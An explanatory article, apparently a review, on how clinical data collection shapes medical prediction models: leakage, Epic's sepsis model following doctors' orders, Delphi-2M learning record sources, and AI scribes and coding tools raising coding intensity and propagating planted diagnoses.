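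For courts, the cleanest solution is to train models on documents written before the decision. Medvedeva and colleagues did this in 2021 with cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Watson and colleagues report that the resulting models were less accurate than those trained on judgments, but add that the drop may overstate the effect of the leak, since early documents can also lack evidence that later influenced the court. Masking takes less work and can be used on published judgments, but it removes only the words someone thought to list.

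A language model may have been trained on a published judgment or a news report about it, in which case removing the outcome from the text would not help. Ovcharov tested for this by comparing accuracy on decisions up to 2023 with accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine models did slightly worse on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. But two models whose training ended before 2025, and so could not have included the newer decisions, lost no more than the others. Memorization therefore seems to have had little effect on his results, although the test can't rule it out.

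Developers who test medical language models can introduce hindsight by showing a model the complete record and then grading a decision from the middle of the hospital stay. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a way to detect this, in which each piece of evidence carries a random four-character code and the model must cite the codes it relies on. A model that cites a result from the fourth day to justify a decision on the second has used hindsight.

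None of these checks removes an entry that was available in time but exists because a doctor already suspected the illness, such as an order for a particular test. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, because a model that passes every timing check can still be of little use before a doctor has recognised the illness.

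## Models that learn how the data were collected

A doctor worried about a patient orders more tests, and the order enters the record before anyone knows the result. A model can treat the order as a sign of illness even if the result is normal. The hour of a test and the source of an entry, whether a hospital, a family doctor or the patient's own memory, can be clues in the same way.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much such clues reveal. They took 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 and predicted who would be alive three years later. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, whether a patient had been given a test, whatever its result, was associated with whether the patient survived for 233 of 272 kinds of test. Tested patients were usually more likely to die, but for 22 kinds they were less likely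 to, including cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups.

The time of a test could be a better guide to survival than whether the result was normal. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high one. Doctors rarely test healthy people at 4 am. Patients tested at that hour are more likely to be in hospital already, which explains some but not all of the difference.

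Agniel and colleagues then compared models that used a test's results with models that used its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Results or timing improved the prediction for 174 kinds of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). Each model used only one kind of test, so the comparison does not show how much timing would add to a model that had the patient's whole record.

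Researchers can also mistake a hospital's routine for biology. Records of critically ill patients seemed to show blood sugar rising and falling over 24 hours, and researchers at first attributed this to the body clock. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, later work found that the pattern arose at least partly because staff took samples more often from sicker patients.

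### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Many American hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Its inputs included whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors had acted on such a suspicion.

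The researchers used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal definition. The table shows the model's results when they counted only its scores up to a certain point.

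| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until then or the first order, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than chance when it used only data from before the first order. When the researchers cut off the data only at the order for a blood culture, the AUROC was 0.53. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so the model was probably relying partly on their judgement.

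But early prediction is also harder because less information is available. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so about 60% of the drop in Epic's model might have happened even without the orders.

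The scoring method may also partly explain the result below 0.5. It used the highest score from each stay. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition 5 hours after admission, while patients without it typically stayed for 86 hours. If the method counted the full length of those longer stays, their scores had much more time to rise.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published findings of positive effects on patients. The model could have such effects even if it adds little to what doctors know, since an alert might prompt a busy team to act sooner.

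### How Delphi-2M turns a medical history into tokens

Epic's model predicts one condition from inputs that its developers chose. Newer models learn from whole medical histories, which gives them many more chances to pick up how the data were collected. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, one of the most closely examined of these models. Delphi-2M is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, but a tiny one with 2.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers trained it on the histories of 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers.

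Each disease is a token, represented by the first three characters of its ICD-10 code, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes. The history contains only the first record of each disease, with the person's age in days at the time. A woman's history might consist of chickenpox at 4, high blood pressure at 52 and diabetes at 58. The model also takes the person's sex, body mass, smoking and drinking as inputs, but does not learn to predict them.

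A chatbot predicts which word comes next, but Delphi-2M also has to predict when the next event will come. It therefore estimates a rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. If λⱼ is the rate for disease j, and Λ is the sum of all the rates, then

probability that j comes next = λⱼ/Λ, and average wait for the next event = 1/Λ.

Suppose the yearly rates are 0.03 for high blood pressure, 0.01 for diabetes and 0.01 for everything else combined. Then the total rate Λ is 0.05, high blood pressure has a 60% chance of coming next, and the average wait for the next event is 20 years. The formulas assume that the rates stay constant, which is unrealistic over decades. The researchers therefore inserted "no event" tokens at random, about one every five years, so that the model updates its rates even while a person is healthy.

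On 100,639 volunteers outside the training data, Delphi-2M's AUROC averaged about 0.76 across diseases when the researchers compared people of the same sex and similar age. It fell to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years away. Codes entered shortly before a diagnosis often come from the investigation that leads to it. *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment*, a review of similar models, also reports that accuracy fell when researchers excluded data from just before diagnosis. Delphi-2M matched established risk scores for heart disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than a single blood sugar measurement.

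### Learning which office supplied the records

UK Biobank assembles its volunteers' medical histories from hospitals, family doctors, cancer and death registries, and the volunteers' own reports. Some sources were unavailable for some people and periods. A gap in one source removes many diagnoses at once, because each source covers different diseases. Records of heart attacks and septicaemia (blood poisoning) come mostly from hospitals, while family doctors and volunteers report mainly common conditions.

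Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned this pattern. For diseases found only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times as high for people whose history already included other hospital records. For septicaemia, where 93% of diagnoses come from hospitals, the predicted rates were eight times as high. The tokens do not include their source, so the model must have inferred it from the diseases in each history.

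An invented example with two groups of 1,000 equally healthy people shows how missing records can create such a link. In each group, 300 people have been in hospital for something else, and 2% get septicaemia whether or not they have been in hospital before. The database receives hospital records for the first group only, so the second group's earlier hospital stays and septicaemia cases are missing. It therefore shows 300 people with other hospital codes, of whom 6 have recorded septicaemia (2%), and 1,700 people without such codes, of whom 14 have recorded septicaemia (0.8%). A model trained on these data would learn that a hospital code more than doubles the risk of septicaemia, although earlier hospital stays make no difference to the risk in this example.

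People who have been in hospital are often sicker than others, and one serious illness can lead to another. Shmatko and colleagues caution that some links may reflect real disease clusters or the usual path to a diagnosis, though others appear to be artifacts of incomplete data. The tenfold and eightfold figures combine both effects, so they do not show how large either is.

A second source can fill some of the gaps. *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a model trained on 356,276 patients who appeared in two databases of the same healthcare institution. It learned to predict a patient's combined list of diagnoses from the list in just one. The model can recover a diagnosis recorded in only one database, but not one that doctors failed to record in either, as often happens with kidney disease and anemia.

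### No deaths before recruitment

UK Biobank recruited most of its volunteers between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join. Someone who died at 45 before joining is missing, so the data contain far too few deaths in that age range. Shmatko and colleagues found that this affected Delphi-2M's estimates of mortality. Leaving these people out also distorts the figures for cancers and other diseases that often kill.

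Recruitment also created a problem. Volunteers answered the questions about smoking and drinking when they joined, which was also when deaths could first appear in the data. A model could therefore learn to associate answering a question about smoking, whatever the answer, with a higher risk of death. The researchers prevented this by moving those entries to random times between 20 years before recruitment and 40 years after it. They acknowledge that this probably also made the model underestimate the real effects of smoking, drinking and body mass.

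To find out how much of what the model had learned applied elsewhere, they tested it on 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80 without retraining it. The model used records up to the start of 2016 to predict diagnoses in 2017. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. Diseases that were easier to predict in Britain were mostly easier to predict in Denmark too, with a correlation of 0.76.

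The small loss is good evidence that much of what the model learned is not specific to UK Biobank, but it is weaker evidence that the source effects are harmless. The Danish diagnoses came from a national hospital register and the register of causes of death, so a link between one hospital diagnosis and the next could still help the model predict diagnoses there. AUROC measures only ranking, so it could also stay high even if the predicted rates were much too high or too low for Denmark.

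### Tests of newer models

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a similar model to see what it had learned. They trained a transformer of about the same size on 5.1 million first diagnoses from 502,383 UK Biobank volunteers. Unlike Delphi-2M, which forecasts the next code, it learned to fill in hidden codes anywhere in a history. It also received the date of each diagnosis and its place in the ICD hierarchy, which groups related diseases into blocks and blocks into chapters.

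The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal numbers into thousands of components, only a few of which are active for any one entry. They then checked which entries activated each component. One component was active almost only for self-reported diagnoses dated July 1. Volunteers often don't remember the exact date of an old diagnosis, and UK Biobank appears to fill in July 1 when they don't.

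When the researchers moved such entries to June 15, the component switched off every time. When they moved other entries to July 1, it switched on in 90.6% of cases. The model had no field for the source of a diagnosis, but the date revealed it. Knowing the source could help the model guess a hidden code, since self-reports contain mostly common diseases. The experiment shows that the model had learned the artifact, but it doesn't show how much the artifact changed the model's predictions.

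Recording patterns did appear in a model built on top of this one. Antal and colleagues used the transformer's internal numbers to identify patients with treatment-resistant depression, defined by repeated changes of antidepressant. The most influential components included ones for anxiety and back pain, but also one for diagnoses recorded mainly by family doctors and one for diagnoses dated between 1997 and 2005. The family-doctor component appeared in only one of three repeats of the analysis, so its meaning is less certain.

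The model still learned the July 1 artifact when it was given the ICD hierarchy, and the hierarchy did not make it noticeably more accurate. In trials with a larger version, the error score was 3.345 with the hierarchy and 3.338 without it (lower is better). Removing dates and leaving only ages had a much larger effect, raising the error to 3.510. Some of the benefit of dates may be genuine, because illnesses vary with the season and diagnoses change over the decades.

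Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, found more benefit from the hierarchy in hospital data. They trained models on MIMIC-IV, from a single Boston hospital, and added the hierarchy in two ways. The first added broader groups to each token, so that a hip fracture code such as S72.001A also counted as S72, S7 and S. The second linked each code in a network to its broader groups and to codes that often occur in the same visit. The hierarchy improved the AUROC in 26 of 28 comparisons, though usually by less than 0.03.

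They then tested the models on intensive care patients from more than 200 other American hospitals, retraining only the final step. The task was to predict who would return to intensive care during the same hospital stay.

| Type of model | AUROC without hierarchy | AUROC with all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Broader groups added to tokens | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Network of codes | 0.565 | 0.587 |

Only the broadest grouping helped the token model, raising its AUROC to 0.571. Thukral and colleagues suggest that broad groups depend less on local coding habits. This fits the finding that many broad disease categories changed little when the United States changed its code list in 2015. But all the scores were low, and the task differed from those at the Boston hospital, so the experiment cannot measure how much accuracy the models lost because of the change of hospital. The hierarchy also contains no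 information about who recorded a diagnosis or why, so it can't correct a source effect like Delphi-2M's.

The collection process also affects how much data each patient has. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that, among 10,000 patients who had anesthesia, those with severe illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. Developers often join patients' histories into one stream and train a model on random stretches of it. A patient with 10,000 tokens then counts about 30 times as much as one with 338, the median in a version of MIMIC-IV that Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) used in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*.

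Outcomes such as death in hospital are also more common in the longer histories. Placidi and colleagues changed the sampling to control how much each patient counted, and stopped the model from using one patient's history to predict another's. Together these changes raised F1 on four tasks by 9.3% of its earlier value. The gains were similar on data from other hospitals, but the researchers trained a new model on each dataset, so these results do not show that a single model would work better in a new hospital.

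Repeated codes can make a model look better than it is. If a hospital enters the code for diabetes at every visit, a model can score well by predicting that patients who already have the code will get it again. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, warn that test scores are inflated unless developers separate new cases from repeats. Delphi-2M avoids the problem by keeping only the first record of each disease.

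Larger models have access to even more of these clues. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) presents Comet, a group of models trained on 115 billion medical events from Epic's Cosmos database. The largest has 1 billion parameters, about 450 times as many as Delphi-2M. Comet generates a patient's next diagnosis, drug order or laboratory result and the time between events, so it learns directly from the orders and intervals that Agniel and colleagues studied. It predicts well on many clinical tasks, but a high score could come from knowledge of disease, doctors' habits or both. The most direct evidence on source effects still comes from models with about 2 million parameters.

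Developers can try to remove such clues. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a language model trained on clinical notes and, during further training, subtracts components that respond to line breaks, list formatting or the placeholders that replace patients' names. A line break, which is unrelated to the patient's health, is easier to remove as a clue than a blood test at 4 am, which may be a sign of real illness as well as of hospital routine.

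### Why a useful clue can fail in another hospital

Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect serious illness. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the test and 20 of those die, while 9 of the other 900 die. A model trained on these records learns that patients with a test order have a 20% risk of death and those without one have a 1% risk. These estimates are correct and useful at that hospital, because the order reflects things the doctor noticed but did not write down, such as how ill the patient looked.

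A second hospital has the same mix of patients but gives everyone the test on admission. The model now predicts a 20% risk for all 1,000 patients, which implies 200 deaths, although only 29 will die. Its predictions also don't distinguish the patients in danger from the rest, because every patient has the same test order. The model could fail in the same way at the first hospital if managers there made the test standard for every patient.

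Whether to use such clues therefore depends partly on the purpose. A hospital can use its doctors' orders to predict how many beds it will need, provided it checks the model whenever practice changes. A system called CONCERN is designed to use such clues, and predicts which patients will deteriorate by analyzing how nurses document their checks. The same clues are much less useful for finding patients whom no doctor is worried about yet.

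Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that developers cannot use ordinary records alone to separate disease from medical practice by comparing hospitals and keeping only the patterns that hold everywhere. Suppose a model gives the same summary to a group of patients at each of two hospitals. Half of the group at the first hospital are severely ill, but only a fifth at the second. If 30% of severely ill patients and 5% of the others die at both hospitals, the groups' death rates will be 17.5% and 10%. The illness is equally deadly in both places, but someone who saw only the summaries and the deaths could just as well conclude that it was deadlier at the first hospital.

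A pattern that holds at every hospital does not prove shared biology, because differences between patients can hide differences in how an illness behaves. The mix of patients can also affect how well a model performs. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

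Shahin and colleagues show that measurements taken from every patient can help, because who has a result then no longer depends on doctors' suspicions. But such measurements can guarantee an answer only under strict conditions. One is that every hospital uses the same test and that the test captures everything about a patient's health that affects the outcome. Another, for diseases that are simply present or absent, is that hospitals with different mixes of patients use two tests whose errors are independent. UK Biobank ran blood tests on all its volunteers, but a single blood sample rarely captures everything that matters about a disease.

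## When AI helps to write the records

Hospitals now use AI to help write the records that developers will later use as training data. An *AI scribe* records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. An AI coding tool reads the notes and test results and proposes codes for the bill. Some products do both. ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, describes AI scribes that search a patient's history for possible diagnoses and suggest ICD-10 codes after the visit.

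The share of surveyed clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to American Medical Association figures cited in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Tools that suggest codes for a human coder to review are already widespread, and newer ones may assign codes on their own. GAO found few independent studies of their accuracy. Some AI scribes may not keep the recording of a visit, which makes it hard for a hospital to check a note against what the doctor and patient said.

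### How a coding habit could reinforce itself

Stummer, who described how German doctors come to code borderline blood pressure as hypertension, argues that AI may amplify such habits. A model learns from old records and suggests a code for a new patient. The doctor or coder accepts it, and the hospital stores it like any other entry. When a developer trains the next model on the hospital's records, the accepted suggestion looks the same as a doctor's own judgement. Stummer calls this the *reification feedback loop*, because people treat a category as a fact about the patient and then rely on it.

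An invented example shows how the loop could turn a tendency into a rule. Two hospitals treat identical groups of patients with mild anemia. Staff enter a code for the condition for 60 of every 100 patients at the first hospital and 40 of every 100 at the second. Each hospital trains a tool on its own records, and the tool suggests the code whenever the estimated chance that staff would enter it is above 50%. The first hospital's tool therefore suggests the code for all 100 patients. If staff accept half of the suggestions for the 40 patients they would not have coded, the number of coded patients rises from 60 to 80. The second hospital's tool never suggests the code. If staff there respond by dropping half the codes they would have entered, the number falls from 40 to 20. The gap between the hospitals grows from 20 points to 60, even though their patients are the same.

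The next round of training does not necessarily widen the gap further. The first hospital's new tool learns from records in which 80% of these patients have the code, and it suggests the code for all of them, as the old tool did. The share stays at 80% unless staff come to trust the tool more or start assigning the code more often on their own. If a company trained one tool on both hospitals' records, the tool would push both hospitals towards the same coding habit.

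A tool can also change the records without having learned from old codes. Some companies sell software that searches charts for any condition that would raise the bill. The payment rules then determine how the records change, and the loop begins when a developer trains a later model on those records.

### What happened to billing when hospitals adopted the tools

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looks at insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Trilliant sells data analysis to the health-care industry, including hospitals. American doctors bill for a clinic visit at one of several levels, depending on its complexity or length. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose at all six systems, by 7 to 12 percentage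 points for returning patients and 13 to 20 points for new ones.

Much of this rise may have nothing to do with AI. Trilliant Health's analysis had no comparison group, and the period it covers starts well before most hospitals had scribes. In Trilliant's earlier study of doctors' offices across the country, a single high-level code for returning patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits between 2018 and 2023. The rules for choosing a level also changed in January 2021. But the share of high-level visits for returning patients kept rising between 2021 and 2024 in every chapter of the ICD, so the rule change cannot fully explain the rise unless doctors took years to adapt to it.

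*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed study from the University of California, San Francisco. It compared how billing changed over the same weeks for 698 doctors there who started using a scribe and 867 who did not. Billing was measured in relative value units, the points that determine what a service earns. With a scribe, doctors billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. TechTarget gives the weekly rise as 5.8%. Part of the increase came from seeing more patients, about 0.8 more a week. Insurers did not refuse a larger share of the claims.

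The two groups' billing had moved in parallel before the scribes were introduced, which makes the comparison more convincing. But doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and those who expected to benefit may have been the first to sign up. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the extra units reflected more care, more accurate coding or exaggeration. They also work for the university whose clinics earned the extra money, and UCSF reports that a gift supported part of the research.

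Developers who want to know whether diagnoses have changed can learn more from the number of diagnoses recorded per visit than from visit levels or billing units. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites two such figures. At Texas Oncology, scribes increased the number of documented diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the number of diagnoses that count towards a patient's risk score rose by 14% per visit, according to Abridge, which makes the scribe and uses such results to sell it.

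In private, investors, insurers and providers seem to agree that AI scribes increase coding intensity. Advisory Board (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that all three groups told her this was clearly happening. The groups disagree about what the extra codes mean.

### Anemia after childbirth

Insurers point to diagnoses recorded for patients who did not receive the care one would expect. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed hospital claims that Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers paid between April 2022 and March 2025. These insurers pay more when a hospital records complications, so they would save money if they could reject the extra codes.

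The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the rest. If all hospitals were the same size, the top tenth would account for about a quarter of the overall increase. Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) reported that the top tenth drove most of it, which is true only if those hospitals are unusually large.

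The most detailed evidence concerns anemia caused by heavy bleeding, a diagnosis that can move a maternity stay into a higher payment band. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals where the code for this diagnosis had become at least 30% more common with those where it had not. The table gives the share of maternity stays with the code and the share with a blood transfusion.

| Hospitals | Anemia code, spring 2022 | Anemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
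|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large increase in the code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Little or no increase | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals in the top row had one transfusion for every five anemia codes in 2022 and one for every ten in 2025. Most of the new diagnoses evidently did not lead to a transfusion. They could still be correct, because doctors usually treat mild anemia after childbirth with iron. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* adds that staff often record this kind of anemia after a caesarean.

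The starting figures also partly support the hospitals. In 2022, the hospitals with the large increase used the code half as often as the others, so they may have been missing cases. Catching up with the others would explain about half of their rise, but not why they went on to 12.3%.

One insurer checked patients' charts as well as claims. It chose a hospital system where the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years, and found that fewer than 20% of the coded patients it checked met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the strongest evidence of wrong codes, but the insurer is an interested party and picked the hospital system because its figures were extreme. Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many charts the insurer checked or which criteria it used.

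They also had no data on which hospitals used AI. They inferred its role from the timing and from press releases, and they cited earlier studies that found the same upward drift in coding between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI was available. A newer estimate from the same insurers has the same limitation. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that they put the extra cost to their plans at about $942 million over two years. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that even their vice president of clinical affairs allowed for "an element of correct coding", though she thought exaggeration more likely.

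### Conditions that were there all along

Hospitals, which earn more from the extra codes, say the tools find illnesses that staff used to leave out. An expert quoted by HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers, makes this argument. In Guo and colleagues' data from Stanford's hospital, most adults whose blood tests showed anemia had no code for it, which supports the argument. A tool that reads every laboratory result could therefore find several times as many anemic patients as the coders did without adding false ones, though many of the cases may be minor.

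The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also argues that hospital patients have become sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler cases now go to clinics. As evidence, it cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. This index is an average of payment weights, which depend on the diagnoses that hospitals code, so a change in coding alone could raise it. An ageing population is also unlikely to explain why anemia codes tripled at some maternity wards and stayed level at others.

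The same number of codes can fit either reading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. Before the hospital buys a tool, staff record the code for half of the patients who have the condition and 1% of those who do not.

| | Before the tool | After: fewer missed cases | After: more mistaken codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded patients who have the condition | 50 | 86 | 50 |
| Coded patients who do not | 9 | 9 | 45 |
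| All coded patients | 59 | 95 | 95 |
| Share of coded patients who have it | 85% | 91% | 53% |

The recording propensity *s* has risen in one case, and the rate of mistaken codes *f* has risen in the other. An insurer who counts codes sees 95 in both cases.

Later models are affected under either reading. A developer who compared the old and new records would conclude that the condition had become 61% more common, although the patients had not changed. A model that used the code as an input would also misjudge patients, as happens when coding differs between hospitals. Fewer missed cases would at least give the next model better labels, as long as the developer did not mix them with the old ones.

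Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, told CNBC that he thinks many of the new diagnoses are legitimate but that some have no influence on care (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Extra codes that are correct but don't affect care would improve the labels for a model that predicts low hemoglobin, but worsen them for a model that uses the same code to find patients who need treatment.

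### How to tell the two apart

A chart review could fill in the table above. Reviewers would check patients with and without the code against fixed criteria, without knowing which codes came from a tool, and count the mistaken codes and missed cases. They should rely on test results where possible, because an AI scribe may have written the note they are reading. If the hospital has kept the recordings, reviewers could compare them with the signed notes, as Dai and colleagues recommend for routine audits. The insurer's audit of anemia codes was a partial review of this kind, covering only mistaken codes at one hospital system.

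A chart review cannot show what staff would have written without the tool. To learn that, researchers would need to assign the tool at random, so that doctors with and without it had similar patients and habits. At present, doctors usually choose whether to use it. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes an emergency department where doctors decided at each visit whether to switch the scribe on. They may have reserved it for certain kinds of patients.

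Such a trial is feasible. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to three groups, two of which each used a different AI scribe. A similar trial that counted diagnosis codes would show how many a scribe adds. Reviewing a sample of charts from every group would then show how many of the added codes were right.

### When one model reads what another has written

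AI can also pass on an error before anyone trains a new model, because hospitals use language models to read charts as well as to write them. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this with 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. A language model read all the notes from each stay and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened in hospital. In two separate experiments, the researchers changed the notes and checked whether the summaries differed.

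To test the effect of clutter, the researchers had a second model summarize the existing notes, then added these summaries to the record until they made up between 5% and 50% of it. As controls, they added equal amounts of either text copied from earlier notes or standard phrases with no information about the patient. The AI summaries made the reader's output worse, while the other additions mostly had little effect. When added text made up half the record, another model rated the output's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rating was 0.47 points lower with AI summaries than with copied text.

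Liu and colleagues call this effect modest, since it is about half the size of the variation between runs. But the output of all seven readers they tried became less similar to the doctor's own summary. Having a model rephrase the copied notes without changing the content did almost no harm, so the damage came from what the AI summaries contained rather than from their style. With AI summaries in the record, the reader wrote more and included more statements that the doctor's version lacked, but hardly any more that contradicted it. Some of what counted as lower quality may have been true detail that a doctor would have left out.

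In the other experiment, the researchers chose a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record. A model rephrased one passage without changing its meaning to make the control record. To make the altered record, it then added the diagnosis to the same passage as a possibility that doctors had not ruled out. The two records were otherwise identical, so if the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record, the added words were the likely cause.

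| Setup | Diagnosis often coded with the patient's main illness | Diagnosis rarely coded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Five other readers | 5.8% to 31.2% | 2.5% to 23.9% |
| Main reader, planted text from a different model | 10.2% | 8.3% |

The difference between 24.6% and 16.1% could be due to chance. The different model's insertions were typically 5 or 6 words long instead of 16, which may explain why fewer of them reappeared. The usual measures of summary quality did not detect the planted diagnoses, so a hospital that monitored only those measures would have missed them.

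The readers nearly always repeated the diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as fact in at most 0.6% of cases. They were following their instructions, which were to write only from the notes and to keep any expression of doubt. The two readers that summarized the original records most accurately also repeated the planted diagnoses most often, so using a better reader does not protect against an error that is already in the notes.

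One of the researchers, a clinician, checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. He agreed with the automatic scoring on 22, but he thought only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were unsupported and found most of the others reasonable for the patient. Seven of those 14 had reappeared in the summaries, and he expected 5 of the 7 to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers had picked the pairs so that half showed a repeated diagnosis, so 7 out of 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

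The experiment is artificial in other ways. The records date from before AI scribes, and the planted text nearly always used the disease's official ICD title, which clinicians seldom use. The researchers tested open-weight models but not the most capable commercial ones. They inserted a diagnosis once and did not follow it through several rounds of notes, and no doctor edited the text in between.

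American hospital coders must enter most "possible" diagnoses as if the doctor had confirmed them. If one model adds a guess and another repeats it, the guess could therefore become a definite code, and then a positive example in training data. This is an inference from the coding rules, since Liu and colleagues did not have anyone code the summaries.

### How much of the loop anyone has observed

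Tools that suggest notes and codes are in daily use, and billing has risen among doctors who adopted AI scribes. It is less clear how readily staff accept the suggestions. *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), a blog post from the medical coding company HCC Buddy, describes a University of California, Irvine, study of 62,811 passages that AI had drafted and clinicians had revised. The clinicians added words of doubt more often than they removed them. They evidently read the drafts and corrected some, but a clinician in a hurry may let an overconfident sentence stand.

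Liu and colleagues have shown in an experiment that AI text in a record can change what another model writes from it. None of these studies trained a new model on the altered records and measured its errors, so the evidence that such records make new models less accurate is indirect. Stummer compares the loop to *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Hospital records should be less vulnerable, because they also contain laboratory results and entries that staff wrote themselves. Researchers could measure the effect on new models by training one on records from before staff began using an AI tool and another on records from afterwards, then checking both against blood tests taken from every patient.

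Stummer proposes seven design patterns, which are general plans for building medical AI systems that handle distorted records better. One would score each code for how likely it is to reflect a doctor's judgement rather than billing. Another would monitor changes in how staff use a code and try to distinguish a new billing rule from a real change in illness. The one aimed at the loop would tag every entry that began as an AI suggestion, track the share of such entries in the training data, and pause automatic retraining if the share passed a limit. He suggests starting with a limit of 15%. All seven patterns are untested, as he says, and he knows of no hospital or company that uses the tagging system.

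Tagging AI-influenced entries would let a developer leave them out, but the share of tagged entries is a poor measure of influence. At the first hospital in the example above, all 80 anemia codes match a suggestion, so a system that tagged every match would tag all 80, although staff would have entered 60 of them without help. At the second hospital there would be nothing to tag, because the tool led staff to leave codes out. A hospital could measure both effects by withholding suggestions for a small random sample of patients to see how staff code on their own.
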